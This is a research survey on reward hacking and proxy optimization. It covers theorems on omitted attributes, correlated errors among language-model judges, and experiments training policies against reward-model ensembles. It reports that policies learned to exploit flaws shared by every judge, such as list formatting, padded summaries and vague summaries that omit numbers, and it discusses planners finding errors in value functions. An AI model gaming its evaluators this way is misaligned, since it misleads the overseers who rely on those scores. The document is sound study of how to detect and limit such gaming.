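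In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth argues that the compactness condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the theorem guarantees harm only if an omitted attribute can fall far enough, which may not be possible. Suppose happiness $x$ and beauty $y$ can't go below zero, true value is $x + y$, and the shared limit is $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. A system that maximizes happiness alone ends with a happiness of about 4.25 and no beauty. That is a loss for someone who started with 3 of each, but a slight gain for someone who started with 2 of each. The condition is also too strong because it excludes every measure of value with a limit on how bad things can get, and optimizing a proxy can obviously do harm even with such a limit.

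Neth proposes a simpler condition, which is that some omitted attribute is above its minimum today and any achievable world in which it falls to the minimum is worse than today's. Together with the first theorem, this implies that optimizing the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing. The condition is easier to believe than compactness, and designers can ask whether it holds for a particular system. Neth also notes that combining several proxies, as Coste and colleagues do, doesn't remove the problem if they all omit the same attribute.

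The theorem applies to a fixed proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that designers who keep replacing the proxy can reach the best possible outcome, as long as the system holds everything outside the current proxy constant. Each new proxy includes the attribute where extra resources would add the most to the true objective and the one where they would add the least. But Neth points out that choosing these two requires measuring how much every attribute contributes to the true objective, which the designers couldn't do in the first place.

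### Checks that cover everything and are slightly wrong

Even if the designers listed everything that matters, they could still get the weights wrong. In the 12-unit example with four attributes, a system that gives the fourth attribute's logarithm only a tenth of its proper weight assigns that attribute 0.39 units. The true value is then 3.11, far better than the 1.83 that results from leaving the attribute out. The loss is limited because the proxy also has diminishing returns, so each further cut to the fourth attribute lowers the proxy's score by more than the last. If the proxy were a plain weighted sum of the amounts, even a small error in the weights would make the system put as much as possible into the attribute with the highest weight, and the true value would be −4.45. The soft maximin functions of Smith and colleagues therefore offer some protection against bad weights, but not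 against a missing attribute.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies AIs whose values almost match human values. It credits Yudkowsky with the claim that human value is "fragile", meaning that optimizing a slightly altered version of it can produce a world that people would consider worthless. In the paper's simplest model, researchers approve an AI if its values match human values on all but a small fraction $\beta$ of possible states of the world. The paper calls the AI's values catastrophic if every way of optimizing them ends up driving human value to its lowest level.

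Cross and colleagues use a railway junction with two switches as an example. People value its four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last setting makes two trains crash. An AI might agree about the first three but value the crash at 1. It is right about three settings out of four, but a strong optimizer with these values will always choose the crash. Cross and colleagues prove that whenever people consider no state perfect, a catastrophic set of values can pass a test of agreement with people's values unless the test requires agreement on every state. A junction with 20 switches has over a million settings, and a strong optimizer will choose a crash if it wrongly values that one setting above all the others.

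In a second model, where the states form a continuum and small disagreements don't count, some catastrophic values pass the test no matter how strict it is. In a third, the AI's values respond to every attribute people care about, but catastrophic values still exist under some conditions.

These results show what could pass the test, but they don't estimate how likely training is to produce an AI that is right about almost everything and wrong about exactly the worst case. An error at a random setting of the junction would often be harmless. The argument for multiple checks relies on worst-case errors being rare, and the theorems don't rule that out.

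In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider an agent that knows its environment well and maximizes a fixed objective that depends only on outcomes. Under their conditions, nearly every such objective leads to catastrophe once the agent is capable enough. This holds even if the objective combines test results, human feedback and a written constitution, because in their model a combination is still one objective. Adding checks helps only to the extent that it adds information about the designers' preferences, and they argue that a safe objective would need an impractically large amount of it.

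In one example, a coding agent maintains the software for an energy grid and is scored on the number of outages and on passing simulation tests. An agent that acted at random would be unlikely to get a single change accepted, so it could do little damage. The danger comes from the agent's competence. Under the same model, limiting its capability by the right amount makes it both safe and useful. The result doesn't cover objectives that score the agent's actions directly, such as imitating people.

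### Where the argument can fail

The argument works only if the system has a further goal that favors bad options among those that pass the checks. Suppose the checks in the 12-unit example only require at least 3 units for each of the first three attributes. An even split passes, and a system that only wants to pass has no reason to take units from the fourth attribute. If the system also wants as much of the first attribute as possible, it will choose 5.9, 3, 3 and 0.1 units. This split passes all three checks but is worth 1.67, less than when the system maximized the three attributes without thresholds. So whether thresholds protect the designers depends on how the system chooses among the options that pass.

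The optimizer must also gain something by neglecting an attribute. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model it always does, because every attribute uses up some of the shared limit. In practice, attributes sometimes support one another. A factory manager judged only on output still has a reason to keep the workers healthy, since sick workers produce less. But this protection can disappear as the system's options grow, for example once it can replace the workers with robots.

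The errors in the checks also have to be large where the optimizer ends up. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states a simple bound. Let $G_H(\pi)$ be the true value of policy $\pi$ and $G_S(\pi)$ its proxy score, and suppose the two differ by at most $\varepsilon$ for every available policy. If $\pi_S$ has the highest proxy score and $\pi_H$ the highest true value, then

$$G_H(\pi_S) \;\ge\; G_S(\pi_S) - \varepsilon \;\ge\; G_S(\pi_H) - \varepsilon \;\ge\; G_H(\pi_H) - 2\varepsilon .$$

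Choosing by the proxy loses at most $2\varepsilon$ of true value, however strong the optimizer is, so an imperfect proxy doesn't always fail under enough pressure. But designers rarely know $\varepsilon$, the proxy's largest error. They know only the errors on the cases they tested, and the errors may be much larger for the policies that optimization finds. In the 12-unit example, the three-attribute proxy omits $\ln x_4$, whose absolute value can reach 2.5. The bound on the loss is therefore 4.9, and the actual loss was 2.56.

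The direction of the errors matters as well as their size. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that adds the same constant to every true reward. However large the constant, the proxy ranks all answers correctly, so selecting the best of many does no harm. An error becomes dangerous when it favors the kind of answer that the search is likely to find.

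Finally, the search has to reach the bad options. The $\arg\max$ formula assumes that the system finds the best permitted option, but actual training may not. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) analyzes policy-gradient training, a type of reinforcement learning that gradually shifts probability towards outputs with above-average reward. It proves that mediocre outputs can stall this process for an arbitrarily long time, even with a perfect reward. A proxy that wrongly gives those outputs a low score can then reach good ones faster than the true reward does. Similarly, a bad output with a mediocre proxy score can slow training down without causing any reward hacking. The theorem concerns an idealized setting, but it shows that knowing the highest-scoring option isn't enough to predict the outcome of training. However, a stronger optimizer gets stuck less often, so this objection is weaker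 for the strong optimizers this dispute is about.

### Learning the rule behind the patches

A child scolded for breaking a white vase doesn't conclude that blue ones are fine. Stuart Armstrong suggests in *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* that an AI could generalize from bans in the same way. He imagines a cleaning robot whose designers forbid it to break white vases, then blue ones, then red ones, and eventually black ones with enamel decoration. Instead of needing a separate ban for each variant, the robot should treat the bans as examples and work out what they have in common.

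Armstrong hopes that a system given bans on breaking vases, vacuuming the cat, bleaching paintings and obeying drunk people might infer that it shouldn't imprison small children. He asks whether designers could provide enough examples for this to work, and whether the system might learn "Manipulate the human" instead.

One commenter was optimistic because neural networks tend to learn simple rules before complicated ones, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colors. Another replied that this works only when the rule the designers want is the simplest one that fits the data. If people give rewards by pressing a button, "reward comes from the button" may be simpler than any description of what they value, and it fits perfectly. Armstrong later commented that he no longer really agreed with the post.

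Language models have made the vase problem much easier, since a model that has read a lot about vases and accidents can guess why someone would forbid breaking a white one. The harder question is how the system uses the rule it infers. A better-inferred rule removes many bad options from $P$, including some that nobody listed. But if the rule serves only as another check, $V$ stays the same, and the system will still choose the highest-scoring option that the rule misses. The proposal solves the problem only if the system comes to care about what the rule protects, which would change $V$.

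### Who would be attacking the checks?

The argument assumes that the system will act as an adversary and probe its checks for weaknesses. One participant in an online discussion asked why anyone should expect this. A public chatbot's restrictions have to withstand attack because some users try to break them. But if an AI is itself trying to break its safety properties, the participant argued, its designers have already made a serious mistake that sturdier checks won't correct.

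The main answer was that the attack comes from the system's own planning. Many designs combine a learned value function, which estimates how good an outcome is, with a planner that searches for the actions leading to the highest estimate. If the value function overrates some strange outcome, the planner will tend to find it. This requires no hostile intent, because the planner is only searching for high estimates. Training can remove the errors that the planner finds along the way, but new surroundings may expose new ones.

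Another participant disagreed, giving the example of an agent that learned to value diamonds but can't tell them from a fake that is much easier to make. That agent would use its planner to find ways to get diamonds, not ways to get the highest estimate from its value function. Learning about geology or visiting jewelers leads to diamonds, and nobody makes this fake by accident. This resembles the previous section's argument that agents don't look for ways to fool themselves.

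The first side replied that an intelligent agent would think of the fakes anyway. A person who cares about saving lives may decide to have people's heads frozen so that a computer can later run their minds. No such case arose during natural selection, and the plan is a mistake by the standard of passing on genes, but the person may see it as a sensible way to save lives. On this view, the agent doesn't have to search for errors in its values, because it will come across some just by thinking creatively about how to satisfy them.

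Both sides could be right about different systems. An agent that plans by maximizing an explicit score will exploit errors in that score, but one that plans differently may not. The person who gave the first answer exempted the language models of the time because they had no planner, but developers now also use reinforcement learning to train language models on long tasks that require planning.

The designers' own selection and training can also put pressure on the checks, whatever the model's goals. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) distinguishes a main system from the helper models that train or check it. The judges in a multi-proxy defense are helpers in this sense. The paper subjectively rates many popular alignment proposals as having a high risk that the main system will exploit its helper, and all of them as having some risk. A flaw in a helper can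 affect what the main system learns to do, whereas an aligned main system isn't necessarily dangerous just because outsiders can trick it.

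## Whether the checks share the same errors

Both sides agree that the defense fails if the checks share the same errors, and their first disagreement is about how common shared errors are. Averaging the judges' scores removes much of the error if the judges err independently, but not if they make the same mistakes. Smith and colleagues argued for using measures that are at least somewhat uncorrelated, and critics doubt that judges built from similar language models meet that condition.

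### Why extra judges stop helping

Suppose $J$ judges score the same answer, and let $e_j$ be the amount by which judge $j$ overrates it (negative if the judge underrates it). Over many answers each error averages zero and has variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two judges have correlation $\rho$. The mean score is then wrong by $\bar e = \frac{1}{J}\sum_j e_j$, which has variance

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{1}{J^2}\Bigl(J\sigma^2 + J(J-1)\rho\,\sigma^2\Bigr) = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \rho\,\frac{J-1}{J}\right).$$

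Inside the brackets, $J\sigma^2$ is the sum of the variances of the separate errors, and the rest is the sum of the covariances between judges. If the errors are independent, $\rho$ is zero and the variance shrinks towards zero as the designers add judges. If $\rho$ is positive, the variance never falls below $\rho\sigma^2$.

Dividing $\sigma^2$ by this variance gives the effective number of judges, which is how many independent judges would have an equally reliable mean:

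$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}.$$

For positive $\rho$, the equivalent number of independent judges cannot exceed $1/\rho$. If $\rho = 0.5$, the limit is two. Ten judges are then equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and a hundred to 1.98.

The formulas describe judges that estimate the same quality. Judges of different qualities can also share an error, as when a helpfulness judge and an accuracy judge both accept the same false claim. However, researchers have mostly measured correlation among models that answer the same question.

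### How much a search gains from the error that remains

The variance describes a typical answer, but a search keeps the highest-scoring answers, which the judges tend to overrate. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) calculate how large this overrating can be when a system writes $K$ answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest mean score.

They divide each score into the answer's true quality, an offset that the judge adds to every answer to that prompt, and an error specific to the answer. The offset can't change which answer wins, so it drops out of the comparison. They also assume that the mean error has tails no heavier than those of a normal (Gaussian) distribution with variance $v$. Writing $z_k$ for the mean error on answer $k$, we have for any positive $\lambda$

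$$e^{\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\max_k z_k]} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{\lambda \max_k z_k}\bigr] \;\le\; \sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{\lambda z_k}\bigr] \;\le\; K e^{\lambda^2 v/2}.$$

Taking logarithms and dividing by $\lambda$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max_k z_k\bigr] \le \frac{\log K}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda v}{2}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $\lambda = \sqrt{2\log K / v}$, where it equals $\sqrt{2v\log K}$. Apart from the offset, the judges therefore overrate the winning answer by at most this amount on average. The winner's true quality is, on average, at most twice this amount below that of the best answer in the batch.

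Since $v$ and $\log K$ enter the bound as a product, a panel that halves $v$ allows the square of the original number of candidates. The table works this out in units where a single judge has an error variance of 1:

| Panel | Error variance $v$ | Bound with 32 candidates | Candidates that give the single judge's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 1 | 2.63 | 32 |
| Four judges, $\rho = 0.5$ | 0.625 | 2.08 | 256 |
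| Unlimited judges, $\rho = 0.5$ | 0.5 | 1.86 | 1,024 |
| Four judges, $\rho = 0$ | 0.25 | 1.32 | 1,048,576 |

Four independent judges would let the designers search a million candidates with the same guarantee that one judge gives for 32. If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the limit is 1,024 candidates, however many judges are added. By the best-of-$K$ formula, going from 32 candidates to 1,024 raises the KL divergence from 2.5 nats to 5.9, and reinforcement learning can go much further.

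The table compares bounds, and the actual damage can be smaller. When Afrin and Shihab simulated judges with normally distributed errors, the overrating of the winning answer never exceeded 56% of its bound, and the loss of quality never exceeded 12%.

The assumption about the size of errors matters more. If it holds, the result favors the defenders, because the bound grows very slowly. A search over a trillion candidates raises the single judge's figure only from 2.63 to 7.4. But suppose every judge overrates the same one in a million answers by 100 points and makes no other mistakes. The error variance is then about 0.01, and a normal distribution with that variance would give a bound of roughly half a point for a million candidates. Yet a search over a million candidates would have a 63% chance of finding an answer that the judges overrate by 100 points, and adding more judges with the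 same flaw would not lower that chance.

The bound also holds for a search that uses earlier scores to choose its next candidates, if the errors stay equally well behaved given what the search has learned. Training a policy against its judges can break that condition because the policy learns which answers they overrate. Afrin and Shihab exclude this case, citing experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues in which some errors shared by every reward model persisted under such optimization.

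To test ensembles of real reward models, researchers had a very small language model, with 360 million parameters, write 32 answers to each of 320 grade-school math problems. Five reward models scored the answers, and an answer counted as correct if it exactly matched the known solution. The researchers set aside 120 problems for the final test and compared all 31 possible ensembles. The full ensemble of five picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single reward models did on average, with an uncertainty range of 0.3 to 5.8 points. Its scores also overstated the quality of the chosen answers less.

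No method of combining the five scores did reliably better than the plain mean. The mean picked a correct answer on 10.0% of the test problems. The minimum, the mean with a penalty for disagreement, and weights based on the measured correlations each reached 10.8%, and the best single judge reached 7.5%. A perfect judge would have reached 36.7%, the share of problems with at least one correct answer among the 32. The generator was right on only 3% of its attempts, so the panel improved greatly on a weak model but still failed on most of the problems that had a correct answer to pick. It is unclear how these gains would carry over to a stronger generator or to a task without exact solutions.

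Afrin and Shihab also tried to turn their theory into a guarantee that designers could compute from data. With 80 problems, the guarantee was too loose to rule anything out. They estimate that a useful one would take about 100,000 pairs of answers.

### What disagreement can't detect

Designers who can't measure true quality can still see when their judges disagree, and the penalized mean of Coste and colleagues lowers an answer's score on that basis. Let $D$ be the average squared distance between the judges' scores and their mean. If the judges have the same offset, the expected disagreement is

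$$\mathbb{E}[D] = \sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}\,(1-\rho).$$

Adding $\operatorname{Var}(\bar e)$ to this gives $\sigma^2$. The total error therefore splits into a part that makes the judges disagree, which averaging removes, and a part that shifts all their scores together, which a search can exploit. Disagreement measures only the first part, so judges that share a large error may agree almost perfectly. Judges may also disagree constantly and still have a reliable mean, if their errors are large but independent.

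No calculation on the scores alone can measure the error that all the judges share, called the common-mode error. If three judges each give an answer 9, it may deserve 9, or it may deserve 4 and all three may have overrated it by 5. Afrin and Shihab prove the general version by adding any quantity $h$, which may vary from answer to answer but averages zero, to the true quality and subtracting it from every judge's error. The scores stay the same, but the common-mode error changes by $h$. To measure that error, designers need outside information, such as verified solutions, or an assumption about how the errors arise.

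Researchers often get the outside information from a stronger judge, as in the gold-judge experiments. An auditor who subtracts the stronger judge's score from the other judges' scores will mistake the stronger judge's random errors for an error that the others share. In a simulation where the mean error had a true variance of 0.625, noise in the stronger judge raised the estimate of that variance to as high as 1.63. If the stronger judge has the same blind spot as the others, the estimate is too low.

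A second reference judge can correct for the noise if its errors are independent of the first one's. In the simulation, adding one brought the estimate back to 0.62. The errors of real reference judges may not be independent. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families and found that their scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on math problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where they tended to rank answers in opposite orders.

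### How often language models make the same mistakes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how strongly errors were correlated among nine language models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 human readers counted as correct. The models' errors had a mean correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. A panel of any size with the same correlation would be equivalent to at most about 2.6.

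The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. Kohli estimates that a panel of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right 94% of the time. On two other sets of sentences, the best member beat the panel.

When all nine judges gave the same label, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 63.1% when at least one dissented, so a designer could sensibly send disputed cases to a person. But with nine independent judges, only about 0.02% of unanimous labels would be wrong, and the actual figure was 9.1%. *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a test of riddles from many cultures, found a similar pattern with two judges. Human graders disagreed more often where the two judges disagreed, yet the judges shared about two-thirds of their errors.

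Rewording the instructions or making the outputs more random hardly changed Kohli's result. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. Choosing judges from different companies helped little, since the three most similar pairs all came from different companies. In a separate task, the judges picked the better of two answers, which is closer to reward modeling, and the correlation was 0.44.

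Some of these errors may actually be correct answers. Many of the sentence pairs are ambiguous, and a panel that reads a sentence correctly is counted as wrong if most people misread it. But this can't explain the whole effect, because on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the human readers agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 independent ones.

Studies of other panels found similar figures. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, report a mean correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used language models to check labels for online shopping, 21 combinations of models and prompts were equivalent to 2.6 independent judges. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. The panel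 still outperformed each of its members, so a panel can be useful even when it is equivalent to only a few independent judges.

Pairwise correlation doesn't show how often all the judges fail at once. Designers need to know this because, when an answer has to satisfy every check, a bad one gets through only if all the judges fail. Suppose two panels each have three judges, and each judge errs on half of all answers. In the first panel, either zero or two judges err on any given answer. In the second, either one or three do. Within each panel, every such combination of judges is equally likely. The correlation between any two judges' errors is then exactly zero in both panels, but all three judges err together on a quarter of answers in the second panel and never in the first.

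*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves this point in general and then measures the failures directly. Chen gave 330 math problems to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 models failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%. Statistical models fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that every model would fail on only 2.1% to 2.3%. The gap grew with the number of models, from none for two to a factor of about 2.5 for all 67. Seventeen is a small count, and Chen gives a range of 3.0% to 8.1% for the true rate.

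Multiple-choice tests can hide shared ignorance, because in a large pool some model will usually guess the right option by luck. For each of 130 multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science, at least one of 52 models chose the right answer. When Chen removed the answer options from 79 such questions, there were 10 that no model answered correctly. These models were solving problems, though, and a model that can't solve a problem may still recognize a bad solution to it.

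Judges' shared mistakes help an optimizer most when the judges all accept the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models chose the same wrong answer in two public collections of multiple-choice results. The first covered 71 models and about 14,000 questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. In the second, with 349 models and about 12,000 questions, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. A third data set, in which 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, also showed strongly correlated errors.

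Kim and colleagues then used some of the models to grade the rest, counting an answer as correct if it matched the grader's own. The graders overrated models weaker than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers they would also have given. They underrated stronger models, because they rejected correct answers to questions they had gotten wrong. A policy trained with such a grader would lose reward whenever it was right and the grader was wrong.

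These studies measure how often the judges' errors coincide on ordinary questions and answers, not on ones chosen to fool the judges. An optimizer that maximizes the mean score will favor answers on which the judges share errors, because errors they don't share tend to cancel. Shared errors should therefore be more common in the answers it finds than in these samples.

### Whether more capable models share more errors

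If errors become more correlated as models become more capable, the defense weakens just when the designers need it most. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more correlated errors, even after accounting for shared company and architecture. They estimate that, among the 71 models, two that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average choose the same wrong option about 13 points more often than two average ones. Hossain and colleagues also report stronger dependence among the most accurate judges they tested, including judges from different companies.

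Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that corrects for accuracy, because two good models agree often simply by both being right. Let $c_{\text{obs}}$ be the chance that two models choose the same option. Let $c_{\text{exp}}$ be the same chance for two independent models of equal accuracy that spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. The measure is

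$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}},$$

so 0 means no more agreement than independent models would show, and 1 means complete agreement. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its group. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes.

They also found that judges favor models that resemble them. A large Qwen model, grading without an answer key, rated a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a much larger Llama model as 67% correct, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). Across nine judges, the preference remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. This complicates the defenders' proposal to build judges from the same generation of models as the policy. Such judges are better at catching mistakes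 in general, but they may be more likely to make the same mistakes as the policy.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) challenges this trend. Models tend to succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones, so their errors can coincide even if they share no flaw. When the paper added the difficulty of each question and answer option to the baseline, earlier findings of excess agreement, including those of Goel and colleagues, weakened and in some cases reversed. Goel and colleagues had also examined difficulty but thought it was a minor factor.

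How much correlated errors weaken a set of checks depends on what causes the correlation. Suppose every model gets the easy half of the questions right, and each has an independent 50% chance of failing on each question in the hard half. Any two models then have an error correlation of 0.33 because of the difference in difficulty. But the chance that ten models all fail on a hard question is about one in a thousand, and it keeps falling as the designers add models. If the ten models all had the same blind spot, adding an eleventh that also had it would not help. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) found that all 32 judges in its panel were wrong together on 38, 8 and 4 items in three data sets, where independence predicted fewer than one. It warns that difficulty could have produced some of this clustering.

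Question difficulty is a less reassuring explanation for shared errors when every model chooses the same tempting wrong answer. An optimizer can exploit that answer's appeal, even though a statistician may classify the appeal as a property of the question.

Even if correlation rises with capability, shared errors could become rarer. Suppose an early generation of judges misjudges 20% of answers, and a quarter of those errors are common to all of them. A later generation misjudges only 4%, but three quarters of those errors are common to all. Shared errors have then fallen from 5% of answers to 3%. *Three Ceilings* (2026), an economic analysis of markets for expert services, assumes this kind of shift, with progress removing individual errors faster than common ones. It cites Kim and Goel and their colleagues in support but doesn't test the assumption. Rarer shared errors would make random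 search less dangerous, but they would offer less protection against a policy that can work out what its judges have in common.

### Checks of a different kind

The correlation formula suggests that designers should look for different checks before they look for more of them. With $\rho = 0.5$, an unlimited panel of similar judges leaves an error variance of 0.5. Suppose the designers add a single check that is as noisy as one judge but makes independent errors, and give it a third of the weight. The variance falls to

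$$\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^2 (0.5) + \left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^2 (1) = \tfrac{1}{3},$$

and the number of candidates that matches one judge's bound at 32 rises from 1,024 to 32,768. No number of additional similar judges could do that.

A check that uses a different type of model can still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, which are cheaper and faster judges. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, and a second decision model from another vendor showed much the same pattern. The paper suggests several possible causes, such as similar training data and overly literal reading of the criteria, but its data can't show which ones are responsible.

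Programs that test answers have a better record. Chen gave 63 hard programming problems to 18 models and ran their code against hidden tests. All 18 models failed on five of the problems, and the tests caught every one of these shared failures. But tests miss other errors. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) cites a debugging benchmark in which running the code helped models fix syntax errors and references to things that don't exist, but not logic errors, which often produce no error message.

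A formal proof checker goes further by confirming that a program meets its specification for every possible input. Its result doesn't depend on how convincing an argument sounds, so language models' blind spots won't affect it. But someone still has to write the specification. If it requires only that a sorting program return a list in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list passes. If a language model wrote the specification, the model's blind spots can carry over into it.

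People seem to make less correlated errors than models do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini models on 568 forecasting questions and found a mean error correlation of 0.77. It cites typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, though these come from other research on different questions. Kohli estimates that ten human readers are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, about twice the figure for the nine models. That estimate treats the readers as interchangeable. It also favors them, because the human majority defines the correct answer and so a mistake that most people make isn't counted.

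Reward models also learn from people's choices. If most raters prefer a confident tone, the judges will tend to prefer it too, and a human reviewer added later may have the same weakness. Human review is also slow. If the judges share an error on one answer in a thousand, a reviewer who reads 300 random answers has a 74% chance of never seeing it. Once a policy has learned to exploit the error in, say, half of its answers, a reviewer who reads ten will almost certainly see an example, but may not recognize it as a mistake.

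## What happens when training continues against several checks

An error that every judge shares does harm only if the policy learns to exploit it during training. Researchers can't tell how often that happens by measuring ordinary answers, so they have also trained policies against several checks and tracked the true score, to see whether the checks prevent overoptimization or only postpone it. They can't tell which from a run that ends while the true score is still rising, so the length of each run matters as much as its final score.

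### Ensembles of reward models

Coste and colleagues say they were the first to test ensembles against overoptimization in language models. In their main runs, they optimized a policy with 1.4 billion parameters against five reward models with 44 million parameters each. All five reward models started from the same pretrained model and were trained on the same preference data. They differed only in the random starting values of their output layer and the order of the training data.

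In best-of-$K$ selection, the minimum and the penalized mean showed no overoptimization even with 12,500 candidates, though the plain mean did when a quarter of the preference labels were wrong. The reinforcement learning runs, however, used 3,000 steps of proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm for this kind of training, and the gold score fell late in training. Taking the minimum or the penalized mean of five judges reduced that fall but didn't eliminate it.

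The decline disappeared when Coste and colleagues also charged the policy for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$:

$$R_{\text{PPO}}(q,a) = R(q,a) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(a\mid q)}{\pi_0(a\mid q)} .$$

With either of the two cautious rules, a penalty weight of $\beta = 0.01$ was enough to eliminate the decline, with no noticeable loss of performance. With a single judge, this took $\beta = 0.2$, and the policy ended up significantly worse. A much weaker penalty can therefore be enough when used with an ensemble, at least for 3,000 steps.

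The effect of further training is less clear. At $\beta = 0.01$, a policy that moves 100 nats from the starting model loses one point of reward, and most of the runs stayed within 150 nats. An exploit that all five judges overrate by several points would still gain more reward than the policy loses by moving that far, and a longer run gives the policy more time to find one.

*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) trained a 1.3-billion-parameter policy for 15 epochs to provoke overoptimization. Against a single judge, the gold score rose and then fell. The paper reports that a low-compute ensemble, one model with three scoring heads, closed the gap. However, the gold judge was a larger model from the same family as the training judges, so it may have shared some of their blind spots.

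A more diverse ensemble should hold out longer. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) tested this by varying the judges' pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. The researchers pretrained five models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed and, with it, the sample of text. They then made five reward models from each pretrained model, so that they could build ensembles of five judges with either the same pretraining or separate pretraining.

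For each of several values of $\beta$, they trained a policy for 20,000 steps, roughly until it stopped changing. A larger reward model then scored the results. The table gives its scores for a chatbot trained against judges of 220 million parameters, with the plain mean as the combining rule:

| Weight $\beta$ | One judge | Five judges, same pretraining | Five judges, separate pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
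| 0.2 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

A lower $\beta$ lets the policy move further, so the optimization pressure increases down the table. Every column eventually falls, so diversity among the judges did not prevent the decline in this experiment. But judges with separate pretraining reached a higher peak, reached it later and lost less afterwards.

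The decline came later with larger judges. With judges of 3 billion parameters, the score from training against a single judge fell from 2.32 to 2.25 at the weakest penalty tested, while the scores from training against both kinds of ensemble were still rising. Those runs can't show whether the ensembles prevented the decline or only moved it beyond the tested range.

The experiments disagree about the best combining rule. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the mean usually did about as well as any other rule and that the minimum did worse. Part of the difficulty with the minimum is technical. The usual formula for training reward models,

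$$P(y_2 \text{ preferred to } y_1) = \sigma\bigl(r(x,y_2) - r(x,y_1)\bigr),$$

depends only on the difference between the two scores ($\sigma$ turns the difference into a probability). A judge can add any constant to all its scores for a prompt without changing its predictions. The minimum may then simply pick the judge with the lowest constant. Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty during the judges' training that pulls the scores for each pair towards a sum of zero. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) nevertheless kept the minimum and the penalized mean as the more effective rules and left out the plain mean.

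Eisenstein and colleagues then found five habits in their policies' writing that every judge in the ensemble rewarded. About half of the chatbot's answers were in list form, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and so did the longest passage they copied from the post. A policy trained to write factually consistent news summaries made them shorter and left out numbers, since a vague summary contains less that could be wrong.

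A list isn't necessarily a bad answer, but the larger reward model's scores gave little indication that anything had changed. The list-writing chatbot scored 2.10, up from 1.50 for a chatbot trained under twice the penalty. The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the judges. For the policies trained against the largest judges, the researchers also used PaLM-2-Large, a general language model that had not been trained on those data. This evaluation revealed more reward hacking, with win rates falling as the policies moved further from the starting model.

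The researchers suggest that reward models estimate their uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers in their training data, but poorly on answers far from that data. Training moves the policy toward such answers, where the reward models may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Their scores then agree, so a penalty for disagreement has no effect.

### Stopping each score where it ceases to help

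Moskovitz and colleagues tried to remove the policy's incentive to go past the peak. Their policy was GPT-2, trained to continue everyday conversations. One score measured how closely the reply's words and phrasing matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question. The researchers used an average of several other automatic measures of wording and diversity in place of human ratings.

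The researchers first trained policies on each score alone, with no KL penalty. Both times, they trained long enough for the evaluation to rise and then fall, which revealed the proxy point, where a score stops being useful. To find the best pair of levels, they fitted a surface to the evaluations from many runs and took its highest point, even if no single run had reached it. A faster method uses only one run, in which they evaluate the policy at intervals and a search algorithm proposes the next pair of thresholds to try.

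Two of their variants then train the policy to stay as close as possible to the starting model while both scores reach their thresholds:

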